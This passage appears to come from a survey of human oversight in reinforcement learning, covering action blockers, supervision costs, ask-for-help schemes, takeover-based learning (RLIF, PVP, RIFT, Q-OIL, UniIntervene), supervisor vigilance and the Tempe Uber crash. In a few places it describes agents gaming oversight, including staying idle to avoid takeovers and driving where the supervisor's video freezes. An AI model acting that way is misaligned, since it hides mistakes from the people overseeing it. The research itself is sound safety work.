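| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing randomness increased attempts from about one in 83 episodes to one in 13, which suggests that randomness wasn't the main cause. Switching off learning reduced attempts both with and without randomness, which points to forgetting. While the agent was learning, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3. Switching off learning therefore isn't a complete solution either, because a designer who does it at a bad moment could fix that probability at 0.3.

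*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) warns that blocking may make an agent too cautious if it keeps the agent away from parts of its environment, and suggests phasing it out as the agent's own policy becomes safe. The Pong results suggest that phasing out blocking is risky while the agent is still learning, because the next update may make a safe policy unsafe.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that calculates the risk of every action from a formal model of the environment and blocks those above a chosen limit. The paper reports a similar pattern in a grid world with lava, where an agent without this protection earned a reasonable reward but kept breaking the safety rule throughout training. Such software needs no human labels, but engineers have to write down the rule and have an accurate model. Saunders and colleagues,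 by contrast, were interested in dangers that people can recognise but can't easily define.

### How much human time blocking takes

The supervisor's time is the product of three numbers:

C = t × ρ × N

Here t is the time a person needs to judge one observation, ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and N is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, so C = 0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

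The value of ρ was low because the agent was a beginner and often tried to enter the forbidden zone, so the supervisor soon saw 120 attempts. After about 200,000 frames the agent had learned to avoid the zone, and ρ rose to about 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent this careful, C would have been 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds. A supervisor would have needed about 110 days without a break, or 333 days at eight hours a day, to teach the Blocker one simple rule.

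A better-behaved agent therefore takes more of the supervisor's time, nearly all of which is spent approving safe actions. The Space Invaders agent caused a similar problem. After the supervisor had blocked it from shooting the left-hand barrier, the agent stayed at the left edge of the screen and never went near the other two barriers. Saunders and colleagues estimated that waiting for examples at those barriers would take 70 hours. They solved this by starting some episodes with the agent in the centre or on the right.

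Some dangers also appear only late in a task. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge it could fall from. A person would need at least a year to oversee that many frames.

Testing a Blocker thoroughly would take still more time. To be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than one catastrophe in 1,000, a developer would need to see it catch about 3,000 in a row. At Pong's original rate, labelling that many catastrophes would take about 111 hours, even though the rule is so simple. The paper doesn't make this calculation.

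Developers can also save time by making the agent seek out danger while someone is watching, which lowers ρ in the formula, or by building a Blocker that learns from fewer examples, which lowers N. Reducing t would save little, because Saunders and colleagues assume that people need at least about 0.1 seconds to judge an observation. This limit also rules out supervising tasks that run too fast for a person and can't be slowed down.

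### Planning with a learned model

An agent can also save human time by learning to predict the effects of its actions. In *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to predict the next state and reward. To choose an action, the agent generated random sequences of actions, used the network to predict each sequence's reward, and took the first action of the sequence with the highest prediction. After 200 episodes, it passed its successful runs to an ordinary learning algorithm, which continued training from there. A person blocked dangerous actions for at most the first 1,000 steps, and then a Blocker took over.

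In a grid of 16 squares, some of them on fire, this agent entered the fire 7 times during training, compared with 54 times for an ordinary agent with a Blocker. In a second grid, an island surrounded by water, the counts were 22 and 157. Even without a Blocker, planning reduced the counts from 162 to 49 in the first grid and from 188 to 100 in the second.

Prakash and colleagues' figures don't support their claim that their Blocker also catches a larger share of dangerous actions, on average, than one trained on the ordinary agent's behaviour. Across four sizes of training set, the two Blockers caught an average of 98 and 98.5 per cent. The new Blocker did improve on false alarms. After 1,000 labelled steps, 81 per cent of its blocks were correct, compared with 70 per cent for the other.

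That same Blocker caught every dangerous action in its test set, yet the agent still fell into the water 22 times. The agent probably reached situations that the test set didn't cover, as happened in Road Runner. The grids were also too small to show that the method solves the labour problem. The first grid has 16 squares and four moves, which makes only 64 combinations of position and action. At 0.8 seconds each, a person could label them all in under a minute.

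### Dangers that call for earlier action

In the Atari experiments, the agent could always avoid the catastrophe at the last moment, for example by moving the Pong paddle up just before it entered the forbidden zone. Saunders and colleagues chose only catastrophes of this kind, which they call locally avoidable. Losing a point in Pong is different because the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames before the ball passes the paddle. To prevent the loss, a supervisor who checks one action at a time would have to understand the game well enough to predict it.

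*Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) tested this limit with a puck that must reach a target without touching a barrier. In one version, the puck can stop from full speed in a single step. In the other, it has a top speed of 0.025 and can slow down by only 0.002 per step, so it needs 13 steps to stop from top speed. A Blocker that checks only the next action works in the first version, but in the second it tends to react too late for the puck to stop before the barrier.

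Before acting, Xu and colleagues' agent simulates its next several steps with a learned model. Four Blockers rate the danger of every simulated step, and if the highest average rating exceeds a threshold, a planner looks for a safer action. This nearly eliminated catastrophes in both versions of the puck task, whereas Saunders and colleagues' scheme, adapted for comparison, prevented them reliably only in the version with strong brakes. Looking ahead also led to fewer catastrophes than the adapted scheme in three other tasks, with a robot arm and a four-legged walker.

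A low number of accidents during training is weak evidence of safety if the agent has hardly been near the danger. In one task, a standard agent without a Blocker had few catastrophes until it learned to walk as far as the obstacle, and then the number rose suddenly.

Labelling took about three hours for the puck and arm tasks and five for the walker. Each judgement took about 0.1 seconds because the person only had to say whether the agent had touched an obstacle. To keep dangerous examples plentiful, the researchers withheld the collision penalty at this stage and sometimes started the agent near an obstacle. This is harmless in a simulator, but on a real street someone would have to intercept every attempted collision or use records of past accidents.

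A developer must also know roughly how far ahead the agent needs to look. Once the agent looked far enough ahead, simulating more steps added computation without preventing many more catastrophes. But if it doesn't look far enough, it again detects the danger too late. Errors in the learned model could also make an unsafe route look safe. In *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024) argue that every real-world system needs a way for people to intervene, but that this alone doesn't make an agent safe. For example, even a perfectly attentive supervisor can't save a puck with weak brakes by blocking only the last action before the barrier.

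### An agent that asks first

Under a scheme called Parenting, the person doesn't have to watch all the time, because the agent stops and asks for help when its surroundings are unfamiliar. Frye and Feige (2019, *PARENTING*) measured familiarity by counting how often the agent had already asked for help with the same four neighbouring squares. If it has asked f times, it asks again with probability pᶠ, so it always asks the first time. With p = 0.5, it asks half the time after one answer and a quarter of the time after two. With p = 0.99, it still asks about 90 per cent of the time after ten answers.

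The agent offers two actions, and a human "parent" picks one, accepts either or rejects both. The agent trains its policy directly to predict the parent's choice, rather than turning these answers into a reward, so it can learn that a rejected action is bad without trying it. In familiar places, the agent acts alone and sometimes asks the parent to compare recordings of what it did.

Frye and Feige tested this on a grid where the agent can fall into water and drown. The table gives averages over 1,000 training runs for each method.

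| Method | Deaths before learning the best policy | Questions before acting | Comparisons afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 2,300 | 0 | 0 |
| Comparisons only | 47 | 0 | 51 |
| Parenting, p = 0.5 | 15 | 25 | 6 |
| Parenting, p = 0.99 | 0.6 | 49 | 0 |

The second and last methods needed about the same number of human answers, but the second led to 47 deaths and the last to fewer than one, because the parent in the last method answered before the agent moved. Some deaths still occurred because the agent occasionally acted without asking.

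An agent that copies its parent might never become better than the parent. Frye and Feige address this by showing the parent longer recordings as training goes on, so that the parent can see the benefit of a move they wouldn't have chosen. In a plant-watering task, the parent's own strategy watered about two plants per episode. The agent performed nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning, which watered more than five.

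The parent in these experiments was a program that knew the true reward and never made a mistake, so the results show how the scheme works with perfect answers. Frye and Feige say they still need to test it with real people. Counting earlier questions also works only where the agent can meet exactly the same surroundings again. On a real street, the campus robot would need to judge how similar two scenes are, and if it treats an icy road as an ordinary wet one, it won't ask. Saunders and colleagues point out that an algorithm that decides when to ask must never miss a new kind of catastrophe, which is as hard as the Blocker's own job.

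### Learning safety limits from human vetoes

More recent research tries to estimate how often a learned safety limit will miss danger. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025), a person watches recordings or simulations of a robot and stops any run that looks unsafe. The method stores the state at which each unsafe run stopped. An alarm then sounds if the robot comes too close to one of these states while it is working.

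The method needs a rule for what counts as "too close". Suppose it has stored one unsafe state from each of 25 stopped runs. In the simplest version, the computer measures the distance from each stored state to its nearest neighbour among the others and sorts the 25 distances from smallest to largest. If the next unsafe state comes from the same source, its distance to the nearest stored state is equally likely to fall into any of the 26 places in this order. An alarm distance equal to the 21st smallest value will therefore catch it with a probability of at least 21/26, or about 81 per cent. The developer can choose a larger alarm distance to miss fewer unsafe states, but with 25 examples the lowest miss rate the method can guarantee is 1/26, or about 4 per cent.

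In one test, a researcher watched 200 simulated drone flights and stopped the 45 in which the drone seemed likely to miss a gate. The alarms' average miss rate stayed below each limit the researchers chose. In another simulation, the drone's controller didn't know about the obstacles, and 52 per cent of the original flights crashed. When an alarm could stop the drone, none of 50 further flights crashed, although the researchers had set the permitted miss rate at 20 per cent. The computer detected the collisions in that test, so the result isn't evidence about human judgement.

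The guarantee covers only missed dangers. An alarm that sounded constantly would satisfy it, so a developer has to measure false alarms separately. The guarantee also assumes that the robot's policy and surroundings stay the same. If the mix of unsafe states shifts so that some group of them becomes 10 percentage points more common, the guaranteed miss rate in the 20 per cent example rises to about 38 per cent. An agent that is still learning can easily cause such a shift, as the Road Runner agent did when it found a new way to die. The method therefore suits a finished policy better than one in training, unless the person keeps reviewing new runs.

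*How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea during training, in a system where the supervisor takes over from a robot hand by pressing a pedal. A learned model predicts when the supervisor is about to take over, and the agent learns to avoid those situations. On five tasks, its success rate was 15 to 30 percentage points higher than that of a similar agent without the model. The researchers keep the prediction out of the reward because it reflects the supervisor's habits as well as real danger, so penalizing the agent based on it could make the agent avoid harmless situations. The agent still learns one person's caution, and the researchers expect that the system might need recalibrating for a much bolder or more cautious operator. A single operator supervised every run, and there was only one run per task and method.

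All these methods can detect a danger only if it shows in the data the classifier receives. In tests for the forerunner of *UniIntervene++*, a rival method's failure detector scored only 0.33 when a robot was inserting a memory module and 0.25 when it was folding a towel, where 1 means no missed failures and no false alarms. The researchers attribute the low scores to failures that are hard to see in camera images. In *UniIntervene++*, a learned supervisor makes most decisions about when to intervene, but a person stays ready to take control.

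## Taking over from the agent, and what it learns from takeovers

Blocking an action prevents one mistake but gives the agent little idea of what to do instead. In a takeover, the supervisor controls the system for a while, often with a joystick, and the agent can learn from the supervisor's actions. The first methods of this kind addressed a weakness in copying human demonstrations, the most obvious way of learning from people.

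### Why copying goes wrong

Suppose an engineer drives the campus robot to the same door 50 times, and a program learns to predict the engineer's steering from the camera image. This is behaviour cloning. The program predicts well in the middle of the path, where its examples come from. Eventually it makes a small error, and the robot ends up nearer the kerb than the engineer ever drove. The program has no examples from there, so its next action is likely to be worse and to take the robot still further from the places its examples cover.

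If the copy makes a mistake on one step in 1,000 and never finds its way back, it will spend an average of about 5 steps off the path on a 100-step trip. On a 200-step trip, it will spend about 19, because a longer trip offers more chances to leave the path and more time to spend off it. The total grows roughly with the square of the trip's length. If the copy could get back within five steps of each mistake, the averages would be at most about 0.5 and 1, and the total would grow in proportion to the trip's length.

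DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), a method from 2011, aims for this slower growth by collecting examples in the states that the learner itself reaches:

1. A policy trains on the expert's demonstrations.
2. The policy drives, and the computer records where it goes.
3. The expert labels those states with the actions he or she would have taken.
4. The policy trains again on all the examples so far, and the cycle repeats.

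*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) describes the theoretical gain as a change from quadratic to linear error. This gain depends on the policy learning to match the expert in the new states. It also depends on mistakes being easy to undo, because knowing how to recover doesn't help after an irreversible mistake, such as a robot rolling under a bus.

DAgger does not prevent that. Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues (2018), in *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems*, point out that the expert only supplies labels and never controls the vehicle, so the vehicle can crash while collecting data. In an earlier drone project, the expert labelled slowed-down video after each flight. Labelling video this way makes it hard to show whether you mean a slight correction or a sharp turn.

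### Who decides when control passes

In HG-DAgger ("HG" stands for "human-gated"), a human supervisor decides when to take over. The supervisor watches the agent, takes the controls when something looks wrong, and hands them back afterwards. The algorithm then adds the supervisor's actions to the agent's training examples.

Goecks and colleagues combined a similar scheme with ordinary demonstrations. Their simulated drone had to land within half a metre of the centre of a small platform, and the supervisor could take over by holding down a trigger on the joystick. Training on demonstrations followed by takeovers gave better landings than demonstrations alone, with 32 per cent less data on average. The reduction makes sense because the supervisor doesn't have to repeat the parts of the flight that the drone already does well.

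ThriftyDAgger lets the agent decide when a person should take over. The agent asks for help when the state is unfamiliar or failure looks likely, within a set limit on the person's time. As with Parenting, the supervisor doesn't have to watch constantly, but the agent has to recognise when it needs help.

### Three signals in one takeover

Suppose the campus robot drifts towards the kerb for four seconds before the supervisor grabs the joystick and steers it back. The correction shows what to do near the kerb, and its timing shows that something had gone wrong just before. The supervisor's inaction during most of the drift, and in the five minutes before it, is also a signal. Methods differ widely in how they use these three signals.

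| Method | Corrective action | Moment of intervention | No intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger (2019) | Copies it | Ignores it | Ignores it |
| PVP (2023) | Gives it a high value | Gives the overridden action a low value | Takes the value from what happens next |
| RLIF (2024) | Stores it as ordinary experience | Negative reward | Zero reward |
| HIL-SERL (2025) | Stores it as both experience and demonstration | Ignores it | Ignores it and relies on the task reward |

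Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) note in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* that an HG-DAgger agent can learn to correct its mistakes instead of avoiding them, because it trains only on the corrective actions. The campus robot would become good at turning back from the kerb but keep drifting towards it.

RLIF discourages the drift by giving the agent a negative reward, such as −1, when it provokes a takeover and 0 the rest of the time. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm then trains the agent on these rewards. Because the return includes later rewards, earlier actions also receive part of the penalty. With a discount factor of 0.9, an action four steps before the takeover carries a penalty of about 0.66. The corrections don't have to be good, so a supervisor who is clumsy with a joystick but quick to spot trouble can still train the agent.

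HIL-SERL, a system for training real robots, keeps a reward for completing the task and uses takeovers to help the robot reach it. Each correction goes into two stores, one for all experience and one for demonstrations, and the learning algorithm draws on both. This takes a lot of human work. *UniIntervene++* reports that HIL-SERL succeeded in 84 per cent of tests across five robot-arm tasks, but a person had controlled the arm for 54 per cent of the training steps. For folding a towel, the person controlled 77 per cent of the steps, and the robot then succeeded 75 per cent of the time. In the forerunner of *UniIntervene++*, which used a partly different set of tasks, the averages were 81 per cent success and 34 per cent human control. Both comparisons come from one laboratory that was presenting its own alternative. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that HIL-SERL sometimes failed to learn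 at all within a smaller training budget.

### Learning without a written reward

HACO and PVP, two methods first developed for simulated driving, have no task reward. Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, adapted PVP for real robots. Whenever the supervisor takes over, the algorithm moves the estimated value of the human's action towards 1 and that of the agent's overridden action towards −1. It then spreads these values through the rest of the agent's experience with the rule

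Q(s, a) ≈ γ max Q(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the actions available there. The new version also trains the policy to copy the human's actions directly.

The researchers trained a four-wheeled delivery robot to drive along a 20-metre corridor using only colour and depth images. Training took 2,000 steps at five steps a second, or about seven minutes of supervision, and the whole process finished within 15 minutes. For comparison, they trained a behaviour-cloning policy on the same amount of human demonstration. Each figure below comes from 20 trials.

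| Test | Behaviour cloning | Learning from takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| Driving straight | 25% | 100% |
| Passing fixed obstacles | 50% | 85% |
| Passing a walking person | 45% | 90% |
| Stopping when someone steps out | 60% | 100% |

A four-legged robot learned to follow a person and succeeded in every trial, including those with sharp turns that nobody had shown it. A behaviour-cloning policy lost the person on every sharp turn.

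These are impressive results for seven minutes of work, but they don't show that the delivery robot is safe. A robot that failed one emergency stop in seven would still pass 20 in a row about 5 per cent of the time. The delivery robot also failed two of its 20 trials with a walking person, in a corridor where it had trained.

Peng and colleagues compared their method with HACO and the original PVP in a driving simulator, with a trained program in place of the human. Their method needed fewer takeovers than either and completed more trips than HACO. The program that replaced the human reached its destination on only about 80 per cent of trips and crashed on about 10 per cent.

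The value rule doesn't discourage every mistake. Once the campus robot has learned to steer back from the kerb, the best action beside the kerb has a value near 1. An earlier action that let the robot drift, and that nobody overrode, therefore gets a value near γ, almost as high as the correction. The copying term doesn't discourage the drift either, since it applies only to steps when the person was driving.

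### Many ways to avoid a takeover

RLIF does penalise the drift, but it gives a perfect score to any behaviour that never provokes a takeover. If the supervisor steps in only when the robot enters the road, a robot that stays in the depot all day scores as well as one that takes the footbridge. Pronovost and colleagues worked out when this matters.

They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The intervention rate of a mixture of two policies is the weighted average of their rates. The possible policies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, and those with the lowest intervention rate fill one corner, edge or face of it. If the supervisor objects to every departure from the best action, only a single corner is left, but if the supervisor objects to just one action in one state, what is left is a face that includes nearly everything the agent could do.

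The useful measure is the gap in true return between the best and worst policies on that face. With the campus robot's original reward, taking the footbridge returns about 3.1, while staying in the depot for ever, at −1 a step, returns −10. Both policies avoid takeovers, so the gap is about 13 and the intervention signal does nothing to reduce it. When the gap is close to zero, any policy that avoids takeovers is nearly as good as the best of them.

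The researchers demonstrated the problem in the game Lunar Lander, where a simulated supervisor stopped the run whenever the lander descended too fast near the ground. An agent trained only to avoid these stops learned to stay away from the ground. The researchers call this agent RLIF, though it was their own implementation of the idea. Separate training runs produced quite different ways of not landing, as expected when the reward doesn't distinguish between them.

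### Staying close to a prior policy

Pronovost and colleagues' remedy, called RIFT, assumes that the agent already has a rough policy, for example from copying demonstrations. It then trains the agent to maximise

J(π) = E Σ γᵗ [ −φ(s, a) − ω D(π(s) ‖ π₀(s)) ]

Here φ is the probability that the supervisor intervenes, and π₀ is the prior policy. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another. ω sets the agent's penalty for departing from the prior policy.

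Suppose that, at the kerb, the robot's prior policy enters the road with a probability of 60 per cent, takes the footbridge with 30 per cent and returns to the depot with 10 per cent. The supervisor always stops the robot if it enters the road. The best new policy multiplies each prior probability by exp(−φ/ω) and rescales the results to add up to 1. With a small ω, the probability of entering the road drops to almost zero, while the footbridge rises to 75 per cent and the depot to 25 per cent. A method with no prior, which spreads its choices evenly over the actions that avoid intervention, would give the footbridge and the depot 50 per cent each.

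More generally, when ω is close to zero, RIFT first rules out actions that lead to interventions, then uses log π₀(a | s) as the reward for choosing among the remaining actions. Pronovost and colleagues prove that the best policy under this objective provokes fewer interventions than the prior policy, unless the prior already has the lowest possible rate. The proof doesn't cover how well the agent does its job. They also prove that no fixed way of choosing among intervention-free policies can be best for every task, so the prior has to contain information about what people want. To test this, they trained an agent only to avoid interventions and used it as the prior. It landed nearly half the time, and RIFT barely changed that rate.

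With ordinary priors, the improvement was large. The table shows success rates in Lunar Lander when the simulated supervisor made different kinds of errors.

| Supervisor | Avoiding interventions only | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 62–66% | 99% |
| Stops the run 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| Misses 99% of the steps that call for a stop | 20% | 95% |
| False alarm in 90% of good runs | 67% | 91% |
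| False alarm in 99% of good runs | 59% | 61% |

At the game's normal speed, 32 steps last about two-thirds of a second, a plausible delay for a person. Missed stops did little harm because they only reduce the average penalty. False alarms are more damaging because they cut good runs short, so the agent sees less of the landing. When the supervisor's rule also forbade some of the expert's behaviour, RIFT agents found new ways to land, such as descending more slowly and circling back for a second attempt.

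If the algorithm records a stop as the end of the task, the agent expects no reward after it. In a test where stops carried no penalty, agents trained this way still learned to avoid them, and their success rate collapsed. The fix is to end the run but still count the estimated value of the next state, as if the task had continued.

The main limitation is that all the supervisors were programs. In the standard experiments, the supervisor had access to the best policy and intervened when an action's value fell too far below the best available. Pronovost and colleagues say they preferred programs to human subjects because they could control exactly how informative the interventions were. Supervising the lander through all 2.5 million training steps would also take a person about 14 hours at normal speed.

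### When people actually step in

Teegavarapu and colleagues compared the usual assumptions about supervisors with how real supervisors behave. Eight people, all familiar with controlling robots remotely, supervised a simulated arm as it learned three tasks. The researchers recorded about 200,000 steps, and people controlled the arm for about 40,000 of them. The researchers separately trained a near-optimal policy for each task and used its value estimates to judge what both the robot and the people did.

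People seemed to react to stalled progress over the preceding steps rather than to single bad actions. The robot's actions were about equally good, relative to the best available, whether or not someone stepped in. On data kept back for testing, a rule based on stalled progress caught 61 per cent of interventions, while a rule based on bad actions, similar to the one in Pronovost and colleagues' experiments, caught 45 per cent. Neither rule was accurate, as only 18 per cent of the first rule's alarms and 11 per cent of the second's matched a real intervention. The study's procedure may have encouraged people to react to stalled progress, since participants were supposed to step in when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress.

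The corrections were often poor. After a typical correction, the shortest route to the goal took 3.2 times as many steps as after the best action. The same ratio was 1.9 in recorded demonstrations. In 30 per cent of takeovers, the robot ended up further from the goal. Depending on the participant, 30 to 48 per cent of corrections were no better than what the robot was about to do. Some of these may have started a different but workable plan, such as grasping an object from the other side.

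The way researchers simulate human supervisors can change which learning method looks best. Teegavarapu and colleagues ranked six methods using four human supervisors, then ranked them again using each type of simulated supervisor. The simulated supervisor that took over when progress stalled produced exactly the same ranking as the humans, while the one that took over after bad actions favoured HG-DAgger, which copies corrections. These findings are a good reason to test RIFT with people, though they don't refute its existing results, which also held up with late and noisy supervisors.

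### Treating corrections as suggestions

The same researchers' method, Q-OIL, gives the agent a bonus for the steps a person controls. The bonus encourages the agent to explore what the person did, while the task reward still determines whether those actions were good.

A bonus for takeovers could easily teach the robot to get stuck, because getting stuck brings a person to the controls. With a bonus of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.9, for example, an ordinary value estimate would pass 0.45 back to the action that provoked the takeover and about 0.41 to the action before that. Q-OIL avoids this by keeping two value estimates. The first is trained only on the task reward. The second adds the bonus to the current step but takes the value of all later steps from the first, so none of the bonus passes back to the actions before the takeover. In simulated tasks, Q-OIL performed steadily with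 bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, but a version with a single estimate failed when the bonus was large.

On two tasks with a pair of real robot arms, the researchers compared Q-OIL with a method that combines reinforcement learning with copying corrections. Q-OIL put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 15 of 30 attempts, while the other method never did. Q-OIL poured coffee beans from a test tube into a beaker in 7 of 10 attempts, against 3 of 10 for the other method. People also controlled fewer of the training steps with Q-OIL: 18 per cent against 25 per cent on the bottle task, and 11 per cent against 24 per cent on the pouring task.

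### Letting a model decide when to intervene

If people step in mainly when progress stalls, a program might learn to do the same. UniIntervene estimates how close the robot is to finishing, as a number V between 0 and 1, and expects V to rise by at least a small amount ε per step. Its risk score is

R = (1 − V) × Σ γᵢ (ε − ΔVᵢ)

where ΔVᵢ is the change in V at each recent step and γᵢ is a weight that is smaller for older steps. With ε = 0.02 and equal weights, three steps without progress at V = 0.4 give a risk of 0.6 × 0.06 = 0.036. At V = 0.9 the same stall gives 0.006, because the robot has little left to do. When the risk gets too high, the program looks up a similar past failure and steers the robot towards a good state that followed it.

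UniIntervene reports 88 per cent success across five tasks, against 81 per cent for HIL-SERL, and a fall in human control from 34 to 15 per cent of training steps. Each success rate comes from 100 test episodes, so the seven-point difference could well be chance. The drop in human control is more convincing. The paper warns that a poor estimate of progress would make the program intervene too early or too late, and that the program may not be able to recover from new kinds of failure.

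The successor, *UniIntervene++*, learns when to help while the robot is learning its task. At each decision point, it chooses between the robot's own policy, a controller that steers back to a successful demonstration, and a program that strings together ready-made movements. It incurs a small penalty for helping, and it periodically withholds help to see what the robot can do alone, since otherwise it might keep helping a robot that no longer needs it. In one task, as the robot's own policy improved, its share of control rose from 36 per cent of the time to 91 per cent.

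Over five tasks, the robot succeeded in 90 per cent of tests, and people controlled only 0.77 per cent of training steps. But interventions, nearly all of them automatic, controlled 56 per cent of the steps. When the researchers removed the program of ready-made movements in two of the tasks, success fell to zero. Some of the human effort has therefore probably moved from operating the joystick to preparing that program. The 0.77 per cent also doesn't include time spent watching.

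### What silence means

Peng and colleagues explicitly assume that actions the supervisor lets pass are acceptable, as many methods do implicitly. But a supervisor may also let an action pass because they were looking elsewhere, noticed too late, expected the robot to recover, or didn't know any better. Participants in Teegavarapu and colleagues' study typically waited for progress to stall before intervening, so they didn't object to the steps that led to the stall.

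Suppose 5 of every 100 actions are bad and the supervisor never objects to a good one. If they catch 60 per cent of the bad actions, 2 bad ones remain among the 97 that pass, or about 2 per cent. If they catch only 10 per cent, 4.5 remain among 99.5, or about 4.5 per cent, which is barely below the original 5. A method that learns from the supervisor's silence therefore needs a rough estimate of the catch rate, which can't be estimated from the record of takeovers alone.

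Which mistakes the supervisor misses matters even more. RIFT still worked when the supervisor missed 99 per cent of the steps that called for a stop, because the misses were random and every kind of bad behaviour still drew an occasional penalty. In other tests, the simulated supervisor objected only to the lander's horizontal movement, and RIFT's failures were crashes into the ground, which that supervisor never penalised. For behaviour that the supervisor never objects to, RIFT falls back on the prior policy, so safety there depends on whoever gave the original demonstrations.

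TAMER, which learns from a trainer's key presses, ignores periods when the trainer presses nothing. Takeover methods could do something similar by recording when the supervisor was watching and learning nothing from the lack of a takeover at other times. This would solve the problem of an absent supervisor, but not of dangers that an attentive one can't see on the screen.

Treating the absence of a takeover as approval also makes the supervisor easier to manipulate. The campus robot can reduce takeovers by driving better, or by taking a route behind the library where the video link often freezes and the supervisor can't see its mistakes. RLIF gives it zero reward in either case.

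## Whether a supervisor notices and acts in time

A well-meaning supervisor who is on duty can still fail to prevent an accident. Suppose the campus robot is about to roll off the kerb in front of a cyclist. The supervisor has to be looking at the right screen, recognise the danger, decide that the robot won't stop by itself, and press the button, and the robot then needs enough room to brake. If each of these five conditions is met 95 per cent of the time when the earlier ones have been, the supervisor prevents the collision only about 77 per cent of the time (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77).

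The steps can fail for different reasons. A louder alarm helps a supervisor who is looking elsewhere, but not one who sees the cyclist and expects the robot to brake. All five steps also have to happen within the same few seconds, so a supervisor who notices late has less time to decide.

### Why a better agent is harder to watch

At 0.8 seconds a frame, a supervisor watching Saunders and colleagues' Pong agent at the start of training would wait a little over two minutes between attempted catastrophes. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 frames, so the average wait grew to 22 hours, or nearly three eight-hour shifts.

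The improvement is still worth having. A supervisor who catches 95 per cent of the beginner's attempts lets one through about every 44 minutes, whereas a supervisor who is asleep lets one of the trained agent's attempts through every 22 hours. Problems arise when a developer relies on the supervisor to catch the rare attempts as well, and so removes other safeguards or gives the agent more dangerous work.

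People find it difficult to keep watching for something that happens only occasionally. In an experiment described in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a blank dial for two hours and report its occasional double steps. They missed more of the double steps after the first half-hour.

Relying on a machine adds to the problem. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reviews research on automation complacency, which means not monitoring an automated system closely enough. Researchers have found it in a simulated industrial control task, in air traffic control, and in real aviation crashes. People are worse at detecting failures in systems that fail less often.

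### How long drivers take to resume control

Researchers have measured how long drivers of automated cars take to resume control, usually after the car asks them to. In the studies reviewed in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. The campus robot would travel about four metres in 2.72 seconds.

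A 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues covered 129 studies of how long drivers take to resume control from an automated car. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021), which reuses its data, lists 18 variables linked to takeover time, including the driver's age, the type of alert, the urgency of the situation and what else the driver was doing. The data consist of 519 averages, one for each set of test conditions, so they don't show how long the slowest individuals took. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites a study in which individual drivers took from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds when there was no emergency. Some of those drivers were probably not hurrying, but a system designed around the average time will give many people too little time to take over.

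Much of this research used driving simulators, and response times in real cars can differ substantially. A driver can also grab the wheel quickly without yet understanding the traffic. A supervisor who gets no alert must also notice the danger first, which these times don't include.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber automated test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The crash is a useful example of failed supervision because the car recorded what its software detected and where its operator was looking. It was not a test of reinforcement learning.

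The operator sat in the driver's seat and was supposed to watch the road, keep her hands over the wheel and her foot over the brake, and take over in an emergency. The car was travelling at about 71 kilometres an hour when its sensors first detected the pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Car's software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not detected the pedestrian | Looks down towards her phone |
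| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and labels her a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle", and predicts no collision | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Labels her "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer round her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision, but holds back braking for one second and gives no alert | Looking down |
| 1 | Still holding back | Looks up |
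| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Begins to steer |

The car hit the pedestrian at 63 kilometres an hour, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

Each time the software changed the pedestrian's label, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it kept losing track of her movement across the road. It also made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The operator was supposed to make up for these weaknesses, but a television programme was streaming on her phone throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road during the previous lap.

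An attentive operator could probably have stopped the car. It came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, about 74 metres from the pedestrian. The NTSB calculates that braking fully within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped it in time. This limit seems cautious, because the NTSB subtracted the car's whole stopping time from the time to impact, even though a car takes longer to cover the same distance when it is braking. With the braking force the police measured, the car needed about 21 metres to stop. The operator could therefore have started braking as late as 2.8 seconds after the curve, but she looked up too late.

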